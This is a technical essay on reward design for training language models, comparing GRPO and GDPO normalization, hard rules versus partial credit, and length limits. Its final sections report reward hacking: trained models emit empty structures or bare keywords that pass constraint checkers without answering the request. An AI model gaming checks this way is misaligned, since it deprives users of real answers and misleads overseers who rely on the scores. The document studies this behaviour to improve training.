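The difference matters when a hard goal competes with an easy one. Suppose a group contains a long correct answer, two short wrong answers and a long wrong one, and each answer gets one point for being correct and one for being short. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so under GRPO the correct answer and the short wrong ones all get +0.58. Under GDPO, before the final rescaling, the correct answer gets +0.73, the short wrong ones get +0.42 and the long wrong one gets −1.58. The correct answer leads only because fewer answers in this group are correct than short. If two answers were correct and only one was short,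 being short would count for more.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues also describe three texts, of which two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. Each text's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three a zero. GDPO does the same if the rewards have equal weights, although they state that it would not. The normalized values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so they cancel unless the weights are unequal.

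Normalizing each reward separately also removes the scale that the designer gave it. A penalty that never exceeds 0.01 ends up with the same spread as the quality score, so any weights have to be applied after normalization. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of training caregiver agents, points out that under GDPO a response that breaks a safety rule can still get a positive advantage if its other rewards are high enough, because the rule is treated as one more component of the score.

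### What separate normalization achieves

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately, without the final rescaling. They proved that GRPO favors whichever reward varies most. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 in very large groups. Normalizing the rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

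They tested this by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a model based on Llama 3.2 3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, GRPO raised this model's average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. A judging model preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Normalizing the two rewards separately gave a readability of 0.69, an accuracy of 0.66 and a preference rate of 68.8%.

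Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, in which a model writes requests to other programs. A correct format earned 1 point, and the content of the requests earned between −3 and 3 points. The results are averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
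| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The version without the division never learned the format, probably because the content reward has a range six times as large as the format reward's. The division makes trivial penalties powerful, but it helped the other version because, when the texts in a group were almost equal in content, it enlarged their small differences in format enough for the model to learn from them.

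With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was smaller, at 40.9% accuracy against 39.2% and 82.2% correct format against 81.6%. Tests by other teams also suggest a modest benefit. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write programs. At the three smaller model sizes, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on average. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO scored 48.9 and GRPO 47.3. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) report about 2% higher accuracy with GDPO on questions about images.

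*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still merges the rewards before each update. GDPO is therefore another way of weighting them, and conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

### An easy reward dominates at most weights

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another, much easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO. On AIME, the model's accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

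The natural response is to reduce the weight of the length reward. When the researchers lowered it from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

They then let only correct answers earn the length reward. They call this a conditioned reward. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

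| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME answers over limit (%) | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH answers over limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2 | 2.1 | 94.1 | 0.5 |
| GDPO, ungated | 53.1 | 0.2 | 93.9 | 0.1 |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3 | 29.2 | 93.2 | 2.7 |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7 | 12.3 | 93.9 | 1.4 |

On AIME, the gate added 3.1 points of accuracy under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO. Part of that gain probably came from the longer answers the gate allowed. With the gate, GDPO produced shorter answers than GRPO and was more accurate, which is the best evidence here for separate normalization. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy barely differed.

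The gate also made the weights work as intended. As the researchers lowered the gated reward's weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily. A designer who wants to prioritize one goal should therefore gate the easier reward before adjusting its weight.

### The smallest deduction that puts rule-breakers below the mean

A fixed deduction for breaking a rule can be too small in one group and needlessly large in another. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a new deduction for each group while training models for creative writing. A reward model rates the writing, and a judging model lists the request's constraints and checks whether the writing meets them all.

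Suppose k of the n texts in a group break a rule, and the program subtracts δ from each of them. The sum of the scores falls by kδ, so the new mean is (Σr − kδ) / n. For every rule-breaking text to be at least γ below the mean, the best of them, with an original score of r_max, must satisfy

r_max − δ ≤ (Σr − kδ) / n − γ

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in δ gives the smallest deduction that works:

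δ = (n × r_max + n × γ − Σr) / (n − k)

In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a rule. With γ at 1, the deduction is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3. Their mean is 5, and the advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Training now reinforces only the first text, which is good and follows the rules. It still penalizes the third text, which is weak but follows the rules, twice as strongly as the second, which breaks one.

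If every text in a group breaks a rule, n − k is zero and no deduction has any effect, because subtracting the same amount from every score lowers the mean by that amount too. Liao and colleagues discard such groups, along with groups in which all the scores are very high or very low, and sample new prompts if too few groups remain.

A rejection score below every passing score also puts all rule-breakers below the mean, but the calculated deduction preserves the order of the rejected texts. For the six drafts, with γ at 0.1 and the soft penalty already subtracted, the deduction is 0.82. Draft B, the near miss, then gets −0.18, while Draft E, the gross violation, gets −1.92. Drafts A and C get just over +1. Draft F gets −0.21, but the five-word Draft D gets +0.23, so the method still needs a quality score that is low enough for nearly empty texts.

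The deduction grows as fewer texts obey the rule. Suppose seven texts in a group of eight score 8 and break the rule, while the eighth scores 3 and obeys it. With γ at 0.5, the deduction is 9. The weak text then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. When only one text obeys the rule, training reinforces it strongly even if it is poor.

Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with training on each score alone and on the equal average of the two (linear weighting). The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter model. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the WriteEval column gives the share of comparisons in which a judging model preferred the output to a reference answer that human experts had picked. ComplexBench and IFEval measure compliance.

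| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval wins (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Compliance only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Linear weighting | 7.13 | 6.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

(The preprint's text gives 6.35 for the writing-only model, but its table has 7.05. Liao and colleagues give 7.05 in both places in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026.)

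Training on either score alone improved performance on one goal and reduced it on the other. When the model was trained only on the writing score, its texts also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Training on compliance alone helped on ComplexBench but not on IFEval, perhaps because IFEval has many countable constraints and judging models count badly.

RLMR beat linear weighting on both kinds of measure. It did the same for three other models, except that one of them did slightly worse on ComplexBench. The researchers tried only one setting for linear weighting and didn't test a plain hard rule with a fixed rejection score. The results therefore support treating compliance as more than an equal part of an average, but they don't show that the deduction has to change from group to group.

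Human evaluators were less decisive, preferring RLMR's text in 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only model and 33.5% of comparisons with linear weighting. The rest were ties or losses. Neither figure matches the 72.75% win rate in the paper's abstract.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

RLMR's checker passes a text only if it meets every constraint. Liao and colleagues argue that in creative writing, a text that meets some of its constraints is no more useful than one that meets none. They also want to keep the model from trading one constraint for another. A slogan one word too long for its space may be unusable, but that doesn't settle whether near misses are useful in training.

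*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. One was all-or-nothing, one was the fraction of criteria met, and one was the average of the two. The benchmark counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion.

| Reward | Complex single requests (%) | Instructions from earlier turns (%) | System instructions (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
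| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of both | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper prints 55.7 as the last row's average, but its three columns average 52.8.)

All-or-nothing scoring did best overall, as might be expected when the test applies the same standard. The researchers also suspect that partial credit lets more of the judging model's mistakes into the reward. But partial credit scored eight points higher on instructions from earlier turns. The compromise was no better than partial credit.

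*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how partial credit can hold a model back. In its simplified model, the pull towards a text is the text's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy produces one text that meets both of two constraints 1% of the time, another that meets only one 40% of the time, and texts that meet neither the rest of the time. With half a point per constraint, the average reward is 0.21. The pull is 0.01 × 0.79, or 0.008, towards the fully compliant text and 0.40 × 0.29, or 0.116, towards the half-compliant one. The policy moves towards the half-compliant text about 15 times as fast, and the fully compliant text becomes rarer. Under all-or-nothing scoring, only the fully compliant text has a positive pull.

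They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests that each carried the same two constraints from IFBench. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit, while it learned both with all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally likely to be met at the start, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both constraints with partial credit despite a large initial gap, and all-or-nothing reward failed. The starting probabilities therefore help in choosing a reward but don't reliably predict which will work better.

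The main danger of all-or-nothing scoring is that a group in which every text fails provides no training signal. If a request has six independent constraints and the model meets each one 70% of the time, it meets all six in 12% of its texts, and about 37% of groups of eight contain no text that meets all six. Partial credit would give most of these groups a signal, but the signal would be unclear because texts that break different constraints can score the same. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the same tradeoff.

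Developers still use the strict version. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), a training recipe, gives a positive reward only when a response meets all its conditions, and its automatically generated requests each have two to six constraints. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) offers a way to keep the strict reward and still learn from near misses. It takes selected failed responses and removes the unmet constraints from their requests, so each response fully satisfies an easier request.

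## Cliff effects at the edge of a hard rule

Draft B of the notice has 61 words and scores 0. If the model cuts one word and the quality stays the same, the soft penalty falls to 0.20 and the draft scores 0.70. Without the hard rule, the same cut would raise the score by only 0.01. A large jump in the score caused by a tiny change in the text, as happens here, is called a cliff.

Cliffs cause four problems. Chance or a counting error can decide whether a text near the limit passes. Texts crowd just inside the limit. Texts far outside it get no credit for moving closer. And a model may learn to stay further inside the limit than it needs to.

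### Noise

If Draft B contains one hyphenated word, a program that counts it as two words gets a total of 61, and a program that counts it as one gets 60. That difference changes Draft B's score by 0.70 points, which is more than Draft A's entire score.

Wrong rejections are common enough to matter. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, reports a manual check of 100 automatic verdicts. All 53 passes were right, but 8 of the 47 failures were wrong. Two of those 8 answers had failed a ban on first-person words because they contained "nos", which can mean "us" but there meant "in the". Errors like these make a model's benchmark score slightly too low. They do more harm in training, because each one pushes the model away from a text that followed the instruction.

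Some tests reject every possible answer. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that asks for at least four "#" characters, although the original checker could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

Many disputed verdicts are about formatting. In an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), correct JSON fails IFEval's strict check if the line "Sure, here is the answer:" comes before it. The loose check ignores such lines.

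*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced IFEval, warns that the loose check can wrongly pass a response that breaks a word limit, because removing a line also removes words. If Draft B's first line were a one-word heading, the loose check would count 60 words and pass a notice that is too long. A loose check therefore suits rules about format and wording but not word limits.

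The strict checks remain in use, for example in *DIAL* (October 2026) for both IFEval and IFBench. The usual way of scoring whole prompts also amplifies checker errors because, as *Jais 2* (2026) explains, a response that breaks any one of its constraints scores zero for the prompt. If a checker wrongly fails 2% of the constraints it examines, and the errors are independent, about 11% of perfect answers to six-constraint prompts score zero.

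### Crowding just inside the limit

The clearest measurements of crowding come from text written by people. Twitter limited posts to 140 characters until 7 November 2017, when it doubled the limit in most languages. Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, fitted a smooth curve to the lengths of tweets and measured how far the number of tweets near the limit exceeded it. Before the change, the excess at 140 characters was 18.4% of tweets written on the website and 9.1% of those written on mobile devices. Afterwards, that excess largely disappeared, but a smaller one built up at 280 characters, of 6.9% on the website and 2.6% on mobile devices.

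Crowding also changes the writing. Tweets at the limit had fewer fillers, adverbs and conjunctions but kept their verbs and negations. *How Constraints Affect Content* (2018) found more abbreviations and contractions and fewer definite articles in tweets under the old limit. It also found early signs that these tweets got slightly more engagement, so shortening a text to fit a limit isn't always harmful. But a word limit rewards leaving out articles, which would be a fault in a notice for language learners.

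Language models have no character counter as they write, and they differ widely in how well they keep to a length limit. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to critique photographs in 50 to 150 words. The models' averages ran from 101 to 151 words, while critiques by people averaged 54. About 80% of the models' critiques were in range, and the rest were too long. GPT-5.5 averaged 116 words and never exceeded 141, but three smaller models were in range less than half the time.

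In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models about contested topics under several word limits. The table shows the average word count for three of them.

| Model | Limit 50 | Limit 200 | Limit 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

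Every model's average stayed below every limit. But with a limit of 1,000 words, all eight models wrote between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much as they did with no limit, so a generous limit can bring text lengths closer to it. These figures don't explain why models behave this way near limits, because they don't show how developers scored length in training.

### No direction far outside the limit

Draft E has 120 words and scores 0. It would still score 0 at 90 words, so the model gets no credit for getting halfway to the 60-word limit. Suppose the lengths of a model's drafts are normally distributed with a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 20. The rule would hardly work, because only about one draft in 740 would fit within the limit and only 1% of groups of eight would contain one that does. If the mean were 80 words instead, the rule would work well, because 16% of drafts would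 fit and three quarters of the groups would contain at least one.

*SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines a length cap in mathematics training, where a correct answer within the cap scores 1 and everything else scores 0. It states that the cap encourages shorter answers only when a group contains a correct answer below the cap and another answer, correct or not, above it. Training then reinforces the short correct answer and discourages the long one. If every answer is too long, all the scores are equal and the group provides no signal. There is also no signal when every answer is correct and fits within the cap. This is an advantage over a penalty on every token, which would continue to encourage shorter text.

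This condition may explain a result in *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of 2,000 tokens. In tests that allowed up to 32,768 tokens, the model still averaged 7,574 on AIME problems. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept its ability to reason at length about hard questions. The model would also behave this way if nearly all its answers to the hardest training questions exceeded the cap, so that it never learned to shorten them.

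### How large a safety margin should be

A model can't control its length exactly, so its best average length lies somewhat below the limit. The following calculation is an illustration with invented values. Suppose lengths vary normally with standard deviation σ, each extra word is worth v, and crossing the limit costs a fixed amount C. If the average is m words below the limit, the expected score is, apart from a constant,

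−v × m − C × (1 − Φ(m/σ))

where Φ(m/σ) is the probability that a text stays within the limit. Widening the margin by one word loses v and saves C × φ(m/σ) / σ, where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. At the best margin, the loss and the saving are equal. Writing the margin as zσ gives

φ(z) = vσ / C

with z positive. The table uses v = 0.01.

| Spread σ (words) | Cost C | Best margin (words) | Texts over the limit |
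|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 17 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 30 | 1 | 23 | 22.5% |

Doubling the penalty for exceeding the limit reduces violations but makes the model write shorter text. Halving the spread in text length reduces violations just as much and lets the model write closer to the limit, so where developers can choose, better length control is more useful than a larger penalty.

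The density φ never exceeds about 0.399, so with C = 1 the equation has no solution once σ is above roughly 40. No margin is then stable, because increasing the average length always gains more from the extra words than it loses in violations. Even with a smaller σ, the model could do better by ignoring the limit, because a text more than 100 words too long gains over 1 point from the extra words, which exceeds the fixed penalty.

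A rejection score prevents this, because a rejected text gets no credit for its extra words. C is now the gap between the score of a text exactly at the limit and the rejection score. Extra words count only in the share Φ(z) of texts that pass, so the condition becomes φ(z) / Φ(z) = vσ / C. This equation has a solution for every σ. With σ at 30, the best margin grows from 23 words to 29, and violations fall from 22.5% to about 17%.

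Real lengths do not follow a normal curve exactly. *From Long to Short* (2025) limited the number of steps Llama 3.1 8B could take on mathematics problems and found that lengths had a long tail, especially under tight limits. A model whose lengths have such a tail may need a wider margin than the formula gives.

### Excessive caution

A model may leave a far wider margin below the limit than it needs. In one of the training runs in *DLER*, answers settled at an average of about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. The Nvidia researchers think the model adapted to easy questions and stopped using the space that harder ones needed. Later in training, all 16 answers to nearly 40% of the prompts were correct, and these answers were short.

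They then discarded every prompt whose answers all scored the same and sampled others in their place. Answers first became shorter and then grew again towards the limit. Part of that growth may be an effect of the measurement, because the filtered batches no longer contained the easy questions with the shortest answers. Filtering did change the outcome, but it is less clear why, since prompts on which every answer scores the same have zero advantage and so shouldn't change the model's behaviour.

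### The case for a plain cutoff

Despite these problems, some researchers prefer a cliff. Wen and colleagues give two reasons. A length penalty needs a coefficient, and each length limit may need a different one, so tuning takes a lot of work. Penalties also make training less efficient, because many of them require the program to generate the whole overlong answer, whereas with a cap it can stop at the limit.

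Wen and colleagues vary the cap smoothly between 16,384 and 8,192 tokens. After three cycles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40.4% on AIME24 with 7,093 tokens at the tight end of the cycle and 43.6% with 10,049 at the loose end, up from 28.2% with 12,333 before training. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general, since a comparison run that switched from a cap of 8,000 to one of 16,000 reached 42.8% with 10,453 tokens. The result shows that a hard cap needn't prevent a model from improving. It provides little evidence about how caps compare with penalties, because Wen and colleagues didn't train a model with a penalty under the same conditions.

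*DLER* includes that comparison. The researchers argue that truncation loses accuracy because of the training algorithm, not because of the cliff, and they make three changes:

- They divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. On AIME24, this gave about three points more accuracy than GRPO at the same length.
- They loosen the bound on how much one update can raise a word's probability. The old bound often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin new lines of reasoning.
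- They replace prompts whose answers all score the same.

With these changes and a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. The researchers then kept the improved algorithm and replaced truncation with three softer length rewards, including those from L1 and LASER. None was clearly better than truncation. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, and truncation took the least training time.

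This is good evidence that much of the damage attributed to cliffs comes from the optimiser. It also fits the truncation runs of Li and colleagues, whose models were trained with ordinary GRPO and lost accuracy on hard problems. But the improved algorithm doesn't always prevent a loss. When the Nvidia team applied truncation to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, its AIME24 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute this to the quality of the public training data, and they recovered the loss by merging part of the change into the original model. All these tests also concern mathematics, where an answer can usually lose a thousand tokens of repetition without harm, while a 60-word notice contains much less text that can be safely cut.

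### Ramps

A ramp like DAPO's replaces the jump with a slope. For the notice, the designer has to choose on which side of the limit to put it:

- **Outside the limit:** the score is multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 at 60 words to 0 at 70. Draft B keeps 90% of its 0.69 and, at 0.62, beats Draft A, although it doesn't fit the space.
- **Inside the limit:** the factor falls from 1 at 50 words to 0 at 60. Draft A, with 58 words, keeps only a fifth of its 0.57, and the 45-word Draft C wins.

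A designer can avoid both faults by using the outer ramp in training, so that overlong drafts score higher as they get shorter, and applying the hard rule when choosing the notice to print.

Systems with graded scores often keep a hard rule for extreme cases. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the length penalty for correct answers to hard problems, but always gives the full penalty to an answer that reaches the maximum length without finishing. *Cliff* (2026; the title does not refer to cliff effects) gives partial credit for the reasoning before the first mistake. Because a long, unfinished answer could contain no mistakes and earn a lot of credit, it gives overlong answers none.

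### Tolerance bands

A tolerance band accepts small violations. If the program accepts up to 63 words, it won't reject a 60-word notice over a miscount of one or two. But this moves the cliff to 63, and a model in training can learn to write 63 words, much as tweets clustered at Twitter's new limit. A band therefore helps against counting errors only if the space has room for the extra words.

The alternative is to keep the true limit but ask the model for fewer words. Ghiasvand and colleagues made the same request with two ranges, 30 to 60 words and 20 to 45 words. InternVL3-8B averaged 58 words with the first range, so many of its critiques probably exceeded 60, and 38 with the second. Llama 3.2 11B dropped from 58 to 44. Asking for less doesn't work for every model. LLaVA-1.6 averaged 97 words even when the prompt asked for 20 to 45. It also wastes space when a model already leaves a margin,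 as Gemma 4 31B did, dropping from 49 words to 37.

### Gradual tightening

When answers are far over a hard length limit, the score gives no direction for improvement. Tightening the limit in stages deals with this problem because some answers at each stage are already short enough to pass. Hou and colleagues compared training with a 2,000-token limit from the start with training in which the limit fell from 4,000 to 3,000 and then to 2,000. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens.

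| Model | Before | Directly to 2,000 | In stages to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% (10,355) | 56.9% (4,650) | 57.4% (3,574) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% (5,914) | 61.7% (3,429) | 63.2% (3,370) |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% (8,763) | 82.7% (4,824) | 82.4% (4,494) |

Both small models did better when trained in stages. Staged training made QwQ-32B's answers slightly shorter but no more accurate. The first model had not previously been through reinforcement learning, so general improvement from the training may hide some of the damage from the limit. The other two had, and both lost accuracy with or without stages.

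Wen and colleagues also found that abruptly cutting the limit from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 sharply reduced accuracy. Lowering it smoothly over the same number of steps preserved more accuracy, and slower declines did less damage. When the limit was raised, an abrupt change worked better because the model spent longer at the higher limit and gained more accuracy from it.

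## Texts that pass every rule and do not answer the request

Suppose the notice for language learners were scored only on two hard rules, a 60-word limit and a ban on unlisted words. Draft C, a plain but usable notice, would score 1, but so would Draft D, which has five words, and Draft F, which makes no sense. Draft A, the best of the drafts that fit the space, would score 0 because of one unlisted word.

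Rule checks give no credit for content, and in practice they discourage it, because every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule. If each sentence has an independent 3% chance of breaking one, a 20-sentence answer passes 54% of the time and a one-sentence answer passes 97% of the time. A model trained on such a score can learn to give very short answers even if no rule limits length.

When the rules require a structure, the easiest way to pass is to produce that structure without any content. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an early example. A user asks for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The trained model's paragraphs read "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on to "Paragraph 5".

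The same pressure exists when a program optimizes the prompt instead of the model. *p1* (2026), a paper on prompt optimization, includes a prompt found by reinforcement learning on IFBench, the test with 58 unusual constraints. One of the prompt's instructions is "Do not add explanations, opinions, or deviations."

### Training on rule checks alone

IFBench consists of 300 requests that people sent to a chatbot, each with one or two added constraints. For training, Pyatkin and colleagues used a separate pool of constraints, 29 new ones and the 25 from IFEval. They attached several at a time to instructions from a public dataset and kept a list of contradictory pairs to avoid. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the check results and does not depend on what the user asked for.

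They applied this reward to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 already trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the scores before and after, and those for a repaired version. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

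| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Rule checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Rule checks and preference score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 | not given |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench after training on rule checks, but its table of results has 44.6.)

Training with rule checks made the model better at following constraints, including kinds it had not trained on, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell by over a third. Its performance in mathematics hardly declined. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the two constraint tests as if the constraints had not been there, and it rated the model's answers from before this training higher on both.

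In one example, the trained model was asked to work out the price cut that would maximize a flower shop's profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model printed the five required words in bold, over and over, instead of working out the price cut.

Training on rule checks can also do less visible harm. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained base models on constraint checks and then gave them competition mathematics problems. As training went on, the models' answers began less often with a derivation and more often with the result, and the models solved fewer problems even with 32 attempts at each. Experiments that controlled the opening confirmed that it affects whether the models reach the right answer.

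The damage also carried over into later training. When Wei and colleagues switched the model to mathematics, the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers, the only kind GRPO can learn from, fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The fall was partly due to success, since 47.7% of prompts now had only right answers, but 50.8% had only wrong ones. They trained only once in each setting, so the exact figures could easily change in another run.

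### Adding a preference score

The repair in the table's last row adds a reward model that scores how good the answer is in general. If V is the reward from the rule checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. Compliance is a gate here, because quality counts only if an answer passes at least one check. With one constraint worth one point, a compliant answer scores 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is empty, and any answer that breaks the constraint scores 0.

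Whether GRPO discourages an empty answer depends on the other answers in the group. If four answers score 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the empty answer, which scores 0.5, gets an advantage of −0.15, so training makes it slightly less likely. If no answer is both good and compliant and the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the empty answers get +1 each, so training makes them more likely. The repair therefore works only if the model can already write a good answer within the constraint at least some of the time.

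With several constraints, high quality can also make up for a violation. Suppose there are three constraints, worth a point each. A weak answer that meets all three could score 2.5, while a good one that meets only two scores 3. RLMR's group-by-group deduction is meant to prevent this.

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, raising the score back to 31.6. On IFBench, however, the model kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points that rule checks alone had gained. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the result as slightly lower on instruction following, which is fair for IFEval but understates the loss on IFBench. The mixed run lasted 1,100 steps, while their runs typically took about 2,000, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

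### The same requests with and without a constraint

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked for this problem in the strongest current models. They ran each model on IFBench and measured constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction is the usual verifier score, with the loose check. Response quality is a rating from 1 to 10 of how well the text answers the request, averaged over three judging models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

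Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses, but not because they were weaker models. Every model the researchers compared got high ratings when it was given the requests without the constraints. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In the most striking case, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to a request with a proper explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the request also called for exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That answer passes IFBench's check, but the judges gave it 2.00. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following using only IFBench's constraint score, and a ranking based on that score would count this answer in the model's favor.

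Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the cause of the pattern, because their training differs in many ways. The OLMo 3 family of open models allows a closer comparison, since its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but answered the requests less well.

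*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, gives a different impression. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 28.3 to 41.6 on IFBench during reinforcement learning, and from 50.6 to 52.1 on AlpacaEval 2. The training mixed verifiers with judging models and included general chat, which may have protected ordinary answers. Both findings can be true if quality fell mainly on requests with constraints, since a chat benchmark with few such requests would miss the loss. Because the training was mixed, the comparison also can't show that constraint checks alone caused the loss.

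Yoon and colleagues trained five models or variants, with and without reasoning, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each and rewarded the fraction of constraints met. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a decline in all five.

Compliance rose most and quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which had been hardest for the models. Answers to those prompts also became much shorter. One trained model was asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list marked with "!?!?". It listed the four words with the marks between them and defined none.

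### Whether favoring the constraint is a fault

Some of IFBench's constraints are hard to satisfy while still giving a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another is a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Someone who adds such a constraint presumably wants it obeyed, so it is defensible for a model to give up some of the recipe to obey it. But a judge that ignores the constraint and rates only how well the text answers the request will mark it down.

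The rating used here is open to that complaint because the judges are told to consider depth and thoroughness as well as relevance and accuracy. An answer that has to be short loses points for depth, even if it uses the space well.

However, people checked every IFBench prompt for compatibility with its constraint, to try to exclude cases where a model could satisfy only one of the two. This check does not remove combinations that are possible but awkward. Better evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who found that quality fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. The model had already given compliant answers of the earlier quality on these prompts, so no conflict between prompt and constraint forced the decline. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model went from failing the constraint to meeting it.

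A user asked what a short piece of Python code does and added that no word should appear more than five times. Before training on rule checks, the model explained the code in three sentences, kept to the limit and got a rating of 7. After the training, it answered only "config", which also keeps to the limit but doesn't explain the code.

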